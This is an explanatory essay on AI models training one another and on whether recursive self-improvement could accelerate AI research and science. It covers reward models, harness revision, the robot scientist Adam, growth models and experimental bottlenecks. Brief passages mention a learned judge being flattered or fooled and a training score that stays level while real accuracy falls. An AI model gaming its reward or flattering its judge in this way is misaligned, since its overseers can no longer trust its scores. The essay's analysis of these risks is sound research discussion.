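# Could AI systems speed up science by training each other, and what would limit them?

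## How AI systems train each other, and how science tests ideas

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use one AI model to train another. A model may write practice problems, supply worked answers, grade attempts or run the training itself. People used to do most of this work. Meanwhile, researchers have built AI systems that propose hypotheses, choose experiments and analyse results. Together, these developments could create a loop in which better models do better science, including research on improving the models. Some researchers expect the gains from this loop to compound. Others think the need for experiments and evidence will limit the speed of progress however capable the models become. Still others expect a large increase in papers and proofs but a much smaller increase in knowledge. Judging between these views requires understanding how models learn and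 how scientists find out whether an idea is true.

### How a model learns

A model here is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and training adjusts these weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and it picks up the patterns in them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The base model it produces contains a lot of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions and completes tasks, and a growing share of recent progress comes from this stage.

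Post-training relies on two main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns by imitation. Developers show it good answers and adjust its weights to make similar answers more likely. Reinforcement learning is more like practice. The model writes its own attempts, something scores each one with a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook built around failed training runs, explains why imitation alone falls short. A model that copies a demonstrator perfectly only becomes as good as the demonstrator, but through practice it can find a strategy nobody showed it.

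A little arithmetic shows what the reward has to do. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the "advantage" of attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (average reward of the group),

where *r*ᵢ is its reward. Training pushes the model towards attempts with a positive advantage and away from the rest. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. Verma's first run sat at a reward of exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was still beyond the model.

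The reward is also useful only if the check behind it measures correctness well. In another of Verma's runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Reinforcement learning may improve models less than it seems to. When Verma compared models before and after this training, accuracy on the first attempt had risen by about two percentage points, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts had dropped by about three. The models had become better at picking their best existing approach and had found few new ones. These were small runs, on one or a few chips, so they do not establish what happens at the scale of a leading company.

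### Four roles in training another model

Mutual training is any arrangement in which one model's output changes another model's weights. The second model may be a copy of the first.

The simplest way for one AI system to help train another is to set it problems. A learner benefits only from problems it sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. As it improves, fewer of the old problems are useful, so it needs new ones. Bengio and colleagues note a shift towards synthetic data, which algorithms or simulations generate, and say it makes post-training less labour-intensive. Some researchers go further and have one copy of a model propose problems while another learns by solving them.

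A model can also teach a student model by writing answers for it to imitate, which is called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the written reasoning of its R1 model to fine-tune other models, in one case reportedly for about $10,000, and some researchers have got good results from as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation is subject to the ceiling that Verma describes. It needs a stronger model to copy, so Bengio and colleagues conclude that it spreads advanced capabilities without directly producing new ones.

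A model can act as a judge, supplying the reward used to train another model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes the standard method, in which people rank pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their rankings, and this "reward model" then scores the answers of the model being trained. The process can run with almost no human involvement. In one stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, a reward model already released by others generates every reward, and the developers collect no new human labels. They use it to judge open-ended quality, where no program can decide whether an answer is right.

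The role of judge invites the most suspicion. Verma points out that a learned judge is itself a model and can be flattered or fooled. A program that runs a set of tests can't be flattered, but it may test the wrong thing. A verifier is whatever decides whether an answer is right, which could be a program, another model or a laboratory experiment. An outside check is a verifier whose result does not depend on the judgments of the models being trained.

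In the most ambitious role, an agent designs and runs another model's training. An agent is a model with a goal and a set of tools that acts over many steps. In *GradReason* (2026), a language model inspects a second network's weights and training history, submits a plan, and inspects the network again after the plan has run for ten rounds of training. The agent in *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) had wider powers. At each step it chose whether to rewrite the software around a second model or retrain that model, and it also picked the algorithm for any retraining. On a benchmark for choosing the right criminal charge out of 191 in Chinese law, changes to the software raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and retraining raised it to 70.1%. But the rewards during retraining came from the same test cases that produced the final score, so the 70.1% is weak evidence of how the system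 would do on cases it had not practised on.

### Self-improvement with fixed weights

Many systems that their makers call self-improving involve no training. Every agent has ordinary software around its model: standing instructions, memory, tools and the code that decides when to stop. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness and study agents that revise it from experience while the model's weights stay fixed. They call this revision "self-evolution" and reserve "self-improvement" for gains established by comparison. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) also distinguishes agents that store what they learn in the harness from methods that update the weights. Hebbar and colleagues list fifteen self-improving and automated systems in a table, and ten of them do not change the weights.

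Changes to the harness can greatly improve a model's performance. Wei and colleagues cite a spreadsheet benchmark on which revised software and instructions raised the score of GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, from about 30% to 78%. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5, a much stronger model given simpler revisions, though not necessarily at equal cost. The revisions gave GPT-5.4-nano better previews of the spreadsheets, checks on its output and ways to recover when a tool failed. This fits Hebbar and colleagues' finding that harness changes mostly improve the engineering and rarely produce expert reasoning that the model lacked.

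AI systems that propose scientific hypotheses usually improve through tournaments. In *CytoCoScientist* (2026), whose full title includes the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for biology, a language model compares hypotheses two at a time. The results determine the hypotheses' Elo ratings, the scoring system used in competitive chess, and the next round refines or combines hypotheses using the model's comments. *EvoScientist* (2026) ranks research ideas in a similar way and adds a memory of directions that worked or failed. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) also attributes "recursive self-improvement" to Google's Co-Scientist, which simply appends feedback to its agents' prompts.

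Such a tournament improves the list of hypotheses, at least by the judge's ratings. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that debates and tournaments of this kind "all reduce to one model grading another". If the weights are fixed, the judge is likely to have the same blind spots in the hundredth round as in the first, unless new evidence or better instructions correct them. A rising rating is therefore weak evidence that a hypothesis is true, and even weaker evidence that the system has become a better scientist. Harness revision still has advantages over training, because people can read the revisions, compare versions and apply them to a model whose weights they cannot change. But showing that models are making each other more capable requires a different kind of evidence from showing that a fixed model has acquired better notes.

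### The discovery loop

Attempts to automate science are much older than language models. DENDRAL, a program from the 1960s, worked out chemical structures from mass spectrometer output. In the mid-1970s AM searched for mathematical concepts and conjectures, and engineers used its successor, EURISKO, to improve chip designs. BACON found equations for scientific laws in data that people typed in. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues observe in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (2010) that most such programs neither ran their own experiments nor fed the results back into the next round. Their own machine, Adam, did both. According to the review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, Adam's designers first described it in 2004 and reported its discoveries in 2009, and it was the first machine to form hypotheses about the function of yeast genes and test them by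 itself.

Adam is a good example because its reasoning is simple enough to follow. Biologists knew that certain enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) must exist in baker's yeast, but they did not know which genes encode them. Adam looked for those genes by repeating the steps of most experimental science.

| Step | How it went with Adam | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Adam looked up genes for the missing enzyme in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences | Reasoning |
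| Select | It chose yeast strains that lacked the candidate gene, and nutrients that should change their growth if the guess was right | Reasoning |
| Test | Robot arms combined strains and nutrients on plates, incubated them and measured how cloudy each well became, a stand-in for growth | Physical |
| Analyse | Software fitted growth curves, judged whether they matched the prediction and updated a model of yeast metabolism | Reasoning |
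| Validate | People repeated some of the experiments by hand and searched the literature | Both |

Adam could set up as many as a thousand experiments in a day, but a typical experiment then ran for four days, and faster computers would not have made the yeast grow faster. People also had to keep the machine supplied and, as *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* notes, maintain the equipment.

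Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. Manual experiments bore out three of these conclusions, and published research supported six more. For one of the 20 hypotheses, Adam predicted that a gene encodes an enzyme called glutaminase, ran tests with 11 nutrients, and got the predicted growth pattern. But the gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same pattern. The gene may also do both jobs. Adam's model of yeast left out that kind of regulation, so Adam never generated the alternative explanation. Every step of the loop worked as designed, but finding the problem took knowledge from outside the loop.

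Newer systems use language models for the reasoning steps. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) survey systems that connect reading, hypothesis, experiment and analysis. They expect people to remain central to framing the problems and judging the answers.

### Sciences that fit inside a computer

Some fields have no equivalent of the four-day wait. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, points out that in pure mathematics and parts of computer science, a computer can hold the problem, the candidate answers and the decisive check. FunSearch, an early example, paired a language model that wrote programs with an evaluator that scored them automatically. It produced the largest improvement in 20 years to one bound in the cap set problem, a puzzle about how many points one can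 choose with no three in a line. A program can also check a proof, accepting it only if every step follows.

Such a loop can run very quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service, which is barely enough time for the yeast in Adam's experiments to start growing.

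Software engineering and AI research mostly fall on the same side of this divide as mathematics, because the experiment is a program or a training run and the measurement is a test score. But a large training run can take longer than Adam's experiments did, and a test score is a weaker check than a proof. The training score of Verma's model held steady while its accuracy fell, so anyone who watched only the score would have missed the problem.

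### Three meanings of "acceleration"

The claim that AI is accelerating science may mean any of three things. One is that each researcher produces more code, experiments and manuscripts. According to OpenAI figures quoted by DeBardeleben, by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. DeBardeleben adds that this kind of increase in output does not necessarily lead to scientific progress.

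Another is faster progress in AI itself, measured by how soon the next model reaches a given level of ability. This case is special because AI research produces tools that can be used for more AI research. If AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems make the next improvement, the process is recursive self-improvement in the full sense of the term.

The last meaning is more established discoveries per year, where "established" means that a claim has survived checks by something other than the system that proposed it. This can differ greatly from the first meaning. Adam could run a thousand experiments a day, but it had twelve confirmed hypotheses, or nine counting only those with support from outside its own robots.

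## The view that gains will compound

The statistician I. J. Good set out the best-known early version of this view in 1965. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than any person could. That machine could design an even better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote this line and reply that the explosion need not follow. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, better designers may still make slower progress.

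*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop of improvement in Good's argument can run through whole companies, with people, agents, automated tests and data centres all contributing. It does not require a single program that rewrites its own code, but each round of improvement must add to the capacity for the next. AI can therefore do more and more of the research without starting such a loop.

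Current versions of the argument have three steps. First, better models do more of the work of AI research. Second, this research produces better models quickly enough that the next round goes faster. Third, the better models speed up the other sciences. Hardly anyone defends all three steps. Most recent writing is about AI research alone, and the best-known case for a transformation of biology starts from the assumption that extremely capable AI already exists.

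### Better models do more of the research

Agents at AI companies already write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026). People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Those may be the most important parts of the work, in which case the agents are only very capable assistants.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark address this worry in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), arguing that AI research rarely depends on flashes of insight. An idea like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, comes along once every few years. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and models are already good at this. Even if models never learn to choose good problems, they write, "a conservative reading of our evidence still implies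 compounding acceleration", because each researcher can direct far more work than before.

The claim that gains will compound seems too strong. Suppose choosing research directions makes up 5% of the work, people keep doing it at today's speed, and models make the other 95% instant. Research would then go 20 times as fast and stay at that speed however good the models became. That gain would be enormous, but it would happen only once. For gains to keep compounding, the human share has to keep shrinking, so models need to get better at choosing directions.

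Anthropic has some evidence that models are getting better at choosing the next step in research. Its staff collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged the suggestion better 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64% for its best model of April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that models have better judgement than researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, although it relies on a model's assessment of the suggestions.

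The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this kind of judgement matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, observes that mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures is only partly useful to them. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or models smarter. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours without showing much ability to open up new fields. Patel expects the same persistence to be more useful when companies apply it to training recipes.

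In AI research, work on prompts and a model's harness resembles mathematics because agents can test changes cheaply. But pre-training is different because it takes a lot of time and money to find out whether a change will still work at full scale, as Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*.

### When does progress speed up?

Suppose that models do take over most of the research. Two effects then pull against each other. Better technology supplies more research effort, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to find. Economists have a simple model for this. Let *A* be the level of AI technology. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by efficiency, so *A* doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Let *S* be research effort. Then

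growth rate of *A* = constant × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how growth responds to extra effort at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth. If it is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth that the same effort produces.

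In most industries, from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more research effort. AI could escape this because the technology can itself do research. Suppose that *S* rises in step with *A*, so that twice the technology means twice the effort. Putting *A* in place of *S* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up if λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1. Here is what happens when β is 1 and the first doubling takes twelve months:

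| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

With λ at 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that an infinite number of them fit into about 7.7 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. No real technology can do that, so at some point the ratio would have to fall. The ratio determines only whether growth speeds up, while how sharply it does so depends on the difference between the two exponents. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the ratio is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93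 times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates much more gently.

### How well does anyone know λ and β?

Nobody can observe either exponent directly, but we can estimate their ratio. If *A* has been growing at a steady rate, then *S*^λ × *A*^(−β) must have stayed constant, with growth in effort just making up for the growing difficulty. So λ/β equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *S*. Cunningham and colleagues assume that *A* and *S* have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

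Small changes to the inputs can raise or lower the ratio substantially. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, the efficiency of the whole training process improves tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, that makes the ratio about 2.1. In another, efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year for pre-training at the largest scale, which makes the ratio about 0.8. The figures for effort are also uncertain. Companies publish how many people they employ, but not how many are researchers or how much they spend on running agents for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than the rate used in the estimate.

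People also disagree about what counts as effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), measured effort by the number of human researchers. They found that software was probably improving faster than this number was growing, which puts the ratio above 1 and suggests an explosion is more likely. Cunningham and colleagues also count the computing power that companies use for experiments. If this has grown faster than the number of researchers, including it lowers the ratio.

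The assumption that effort rises in step with technology is just as shaky. Cunningham and colleagues try to replace it with data, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They calculate that, with a ratio of 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. In spring 2026 Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. This works out at 9% a point, and the researchers' estimate was probably too high. In the simple model, doubling *A* currently raises research effort by about half, but effort would have to double for the loop to sustain itself.

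If these figures are right, the loop exists but is too weak to keep accelerating by itself. It seems to be getting stronger, though, since each recent step in capability has helped researchers more than earlier steps did. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, an independent testing organisation. In a note that METR (2026) published alongside the paper, they call the calculation "very loose" and say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

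An acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a training process with two parts, only one of which agents can improve. If the parts cost the same and agents reduce the cost of theirs to zero, the total cost halves, then falls no further until someone finds a way to improve the other part. Some parts also have a natural limit. If the code that runs on the chips already achieves half of the maximum possible efficiency, research can at most double it.

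### Cotra's extrapolation

In November 2026 METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, worked out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster the researchers must be working to produce that speed-up.

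AI progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit. To double the total from two units to four with no extra computing power, better methods have to contribute three units, so research on methods has to go three times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times. But finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour, and going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra arrives at perhaps ten times as much labour, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff have informally put the figure at about twelve.

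This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. If labour is a poor substitute, the researchers must have sped up by even more than ten times to produce the same overall effect, and further gains will be harder to get.

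Cotra then writes that "[i]f acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". (Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at practically everything.) In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) describes how compounding might look, with a twofold speed-up this year, then a fourfold one, then an eightfold one.

Cotra qualifies the claim with "if" and "naive", and a large speed-up isn't necessarily self-sustaining. On Cotra's own assumptions, ten times as much labour makes research about 3.2 times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points on the Epoch index by the summer, so the average productivity gain is at most about 7% a point. The same conversion cuts the spring figure from 9% to about 4%. The benefit per point has therefore probably risen a good deal, but the average is still only about half of the 15% that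 Cunningham and colleagues' calculation requires. However, an average going back to early 2025 could hide a much steeper climb in recent months, and what happens next depends on the latest slope.

Forecasters have reacted strongly to METR's report. Before the report, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect this to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Other forecasters have moved less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two researchers how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at about 20%.

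### From AI research to biology

These calculations leave out sciences such as biology. The loop depends on models being good at improving AI, and Cunningham and colleagues show that it could keep accelerating while AI's abilities in other areas hardly changed. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might solve old problems in mathematics while progress in messier fields stayed slow. Patel, by contrast, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field soon after it automates AI research, and by 2030 at the latest. This assumes that skill at improving AI carries over to all other fields.

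The fullest argument for the step to biology is *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published in October 2024. He starts from a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can operate laboratory equipment remotely, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could achieve in five to ten years, without arguing that AI will improve itself.

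His answer depends on what science needs besides intelligence. Amodei lists five things that could hold back even very intelligent machines, much as a lack of planes would hold back an air force with plenty of pilots. Cells, animals and hardware work at their own speed. The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a far better predictor could forecast them only slightly further ahead. Laws, ethics and people's habits restrict what anyone can do, and physics also imposes limits. Amodei expects intelligent machines to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing a cell test that replaces a slow animal experiment.

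He nevertheless thinks that powerful AI could make biology's major discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He argues that more than half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, such as gene sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. Most of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

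This is a better argument than an appeal to intelligence alone, because it says where the extra intelligence would help. Its weak point is that it relies on hindsight. CRISPR looks like an obvious missed opportunity now, but nobody has counted the ideas that looked equally promising at the time and led nowhere, and telling the two apart takes experiments. Amodei also says that some discoveries came late because other scientists failed to support them, and mentions the inventor of mRNA vaccines. In such cases somebody already had the idea but lacked money and backing. More geniuses might help with that, or they might produce more ideas that nobody funds.

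Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess, and he is "very skeptical" that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and many take a fixed amount of time. So even in this optimistic account, biology becomes much faster but doesn't keep accelerating indefinitely, whereas the AI research loop might. His reasons also don't automatically apply to materials science, which he includes among the fields where the outside world limits the speed of progress.

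In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also discuss "a century in a decade", but for technology in general. They treat the resulting "technology explosion" as separate from the rise in AI capabilities.

### A chain reaction of evidence

Experimental results could also compound, even if the models stayed the same. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) proposes a network of automated laboratories that share all their records, including failures and odd results that never get published. A failed experiment in one field could suggest a hypothesis in another, and testing that hypothesis would produce new evidence for the other laboratories. Ding argues that a "scientific memory wall" now prevents this, because AI systems learn mostly from papers, which appear late and leave out most of what went wrong.

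The proposed system would have three levels of control. Software in each laboratory would run the experiments. Above it, a coordinating system would combine evidence from different fields and decide which ideas to test, where and how. A third, slower level would check whether the scores guiding these decisions still matched real progress, and would change the scores if they didn't.

There is evidence that records of failed experiments are worth keeping. Ding describes a model trained on both successful and failed attempts to make materials in hot water under pressure. The conditions it recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that experienced people chose. In other work, researchers searched about 22,000 old mass spectrometry records for unnoticed reactions and confirmed some with new experiments.

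These cases show that old data can improve later work on similar problems. Ding's network would grow like a nuclear chain reaction only if each result led, on average, to more than one further useful result. Ding does not estimate this average, and nobody has built the network. Ding also expects testing to become the main bottleneck as hypotheses become quick to produce, because reliable experiments are slow and expensive, and the computer predictions that might replace them still give false positives.

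## The view that experiments and evidence set the pace

A different view of AI and science starts from Ding's expectation that testing will become the main bottleneck. People who hold it can accept that AI will become extremely good at scientific reasoning, but they think science will still move only as fast as experiments can run and scientists can work out what the results show. Some of them build these AI systems. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's description of science as conjectures and refutations. It argues that AI agents have made conjectures easy to produce in large numbers, but that refuting them is still mostly physical and institutional work, which is slow and expensive.

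DeBardeleben starts from a stronger premise, that machines have become better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task a computer can do, and asks what would then hold science back. The argument therefore doesn't depend on doubts about how good the models will get.

### Why slow steps matter so much

A ten-year project might consist of four years of reasoning and six years of experiments. If AI makes the reasoning 100 times faster, those four years shrink to about two weeks. The project still takes 6.04 years, so it goes only about 1.66 times as fast. Instant reasoning would raise the speedup to about 1.67.

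This is an example of Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If a fraction *p* of the time goes on work that becomes *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. The same rule gives the limit of 20 in the earlier example, where people kept 5% of the research.

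Amdahl's law applies to the length of a single project. With enough laboratories, a hundred teams could do their six years of experiments at the same time, and science would get a hundred results instead of one, though none would arrive sooner. The law also applies only to a fixed list of steps, but a scientist who thinks harder may find a way to skip an experiment, so we need a model in which reasoning can partly replace experiments.

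### How far can reasoning replace experiments?

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher the number, the more easily one can stand in for the other. Let *C* be the amount of reasoning and *E* the amount of experiment, both equal to 1 today. If the two have equal weight, research output is

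*Y* = (0.5 × *C*^ρ + 0.5 × *E*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ (rho) is −1 and the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*C* + 0.5/*E*).

Ten times as much reasoning then raises output to 1.82, and unlimited reasoning at most doubles it. (This is the same as Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time on each.) The result depends heavily on the elasticity, as we can see by increasing reasoning while the amount of experiment stays at 1:

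| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the reasoning | With 100 times | With unlimited reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | No limit |

Much of the disagreement about AI and science is over which row is right. Cotra's assumption that AI progress rises with the square root of labour belongs in the row for 1, where there is no ceiling. Any value below 1 implies a ceiling that only more or better experiments can raise.

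Economists call inputs that limit output in this way "weak links". Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI in a 2017 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They built on William Baumol's observation that when productivity rises quickly in one part of the economy, that part's products get cheaper and its share of the economy shrinks. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

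They applied the same reasoning to the production of ideas, with an elasticity below 1. If AI takes over some research tasks and then stops, human researchers become the scarce input and the gain happens only once. If AI keeps taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, growth stays higher because the same researchers concentrate on fewer tasks. Growth explodes only if AI takes over every task. With an elasticity above 1, growth in their model explodes even without automation, because the economy accumulates capital. Nothing like that has happened, which is one reason to think the elasticity is below 1.

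In this model, human labour is the scarce input, and running an experiment is a task that machines can take over. But the yeast used by the robot Adam still needed four days to grow. Even fully automated laboratory science might therefore be limited by how long experiments take, which the model doesn't include.

The usual evidence for a low elasticity comes from the history of automation, not from laboratories. Jones and Tonetti fitted a weak-link model to that history and found that AI makes growth accelerate, but "remarkably" slowly. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), their figures suggest that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that the model uses an elasticity of 0.2, a fixed set of tasks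 and an automation rate of about 2% a year, based on a century of machines that were much less general than AI.

This objection to the automation rate is reasonable, but it applies better to some weak links than to others. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which hypothesis to test. A more general AI could learn to make that decision, but it still couldn't make yeast grow in an afternoon.

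### What would remain scarce

DeBardeleben expects four things to stay scarce when reasoning is abundant: selection, physical access, validation and institutional choice. He illustrates them with an imaginary search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. Agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut the list to 40. The programme picks six to make, but the instrument schedule has room for only two, and proposing more compositions would not change that. Researchers then have to check the measurements against calibration and processing records before they can call either material a success. The project leader may also have to choose between the most informative candidate and the one most useful for an urgent mission.

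**Selection** means deciding which questions and candidates should get scarce resources. It looks like a reasoning task, so better models should help. DeBardeleben worries that the projects in a programme can each look sensible while all resting on the same mistaken assumption. He suggests using several models to keep competing ideas under consideration, and reserving some experiments for testing the assumptions.

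Using several models may not help much. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from four companies about 100 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses extending each one. They used a diversity measure to estimate how many hypotheses were effectively different. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones, while ten from ten different models amounted to 3.6. In biology, the figure rose from 2.6 to 3.1. Extending the same paper accounts for some of the similarity, but not for why using different models added so little.

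Bisht and colleagues think post-training is partly to blame, because it rewards answers that human raters find familiar. Like Ding, they also blame what published papers leave out, including much of the practical skill of laboratory work. They cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. If they are right, good scientific reasoning is currently scarcer than DeBardeleben assumes. They say larger models and better harnesses won't solve these problems by themselves, but they propose changes that include recording failed experiments and revising post-training. Their argument therefore supports redesigning AI scientists and doesn't imply a permanent limit.

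**Physical access** is harder to expand. Particle accelerators have a fixed amount of beam time, and some observations can't be repeated. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, warn that automated hypothesis generation could simply move the backlog to laboratory experiments. Clinical trials also need volunteers, and AI that reasons better could worsen the shortage by finding treatments for ever more specific groups of patients, which would leave each trial with fewer people to recruit from.

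Drug development shows what can happen when only the early steps improve. Tomašev and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has doubled roughly every nine years, despite advances in computational design and automated screening. This trend is called Eroom's law, after Moore's law (the long-running growth in computing power) with "Moore" spelled backwards. Trials are a major reason for the rising cost, which is consistent with the weak-link argument. But new drugs also have to improve on a growing number of existing ones, so costs would probably have risen even if trials had stayed cheap.

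In materials science, computers can suggest crystals much faster than laboratories can make them. Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and Bisht and colleagues report that other researchers had made 736 of them by the time the work was published. That is about one in 3,000, but it isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. A later review found that the overwhelming majority of the proposed structures were not new, could not be made with current technology or had no practical use.

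**Validation** means working out which claims the evidence supports, and this requires interpreting measurements. For example, a measurement of how well a battery material conducts combines the effects of the material itself, the boundaries between its grains and the electrical contacts, and separating them takes experience. DeBardeleben adds that agreement between models is weak support for a claim, because models with similar training can make the same mistake.

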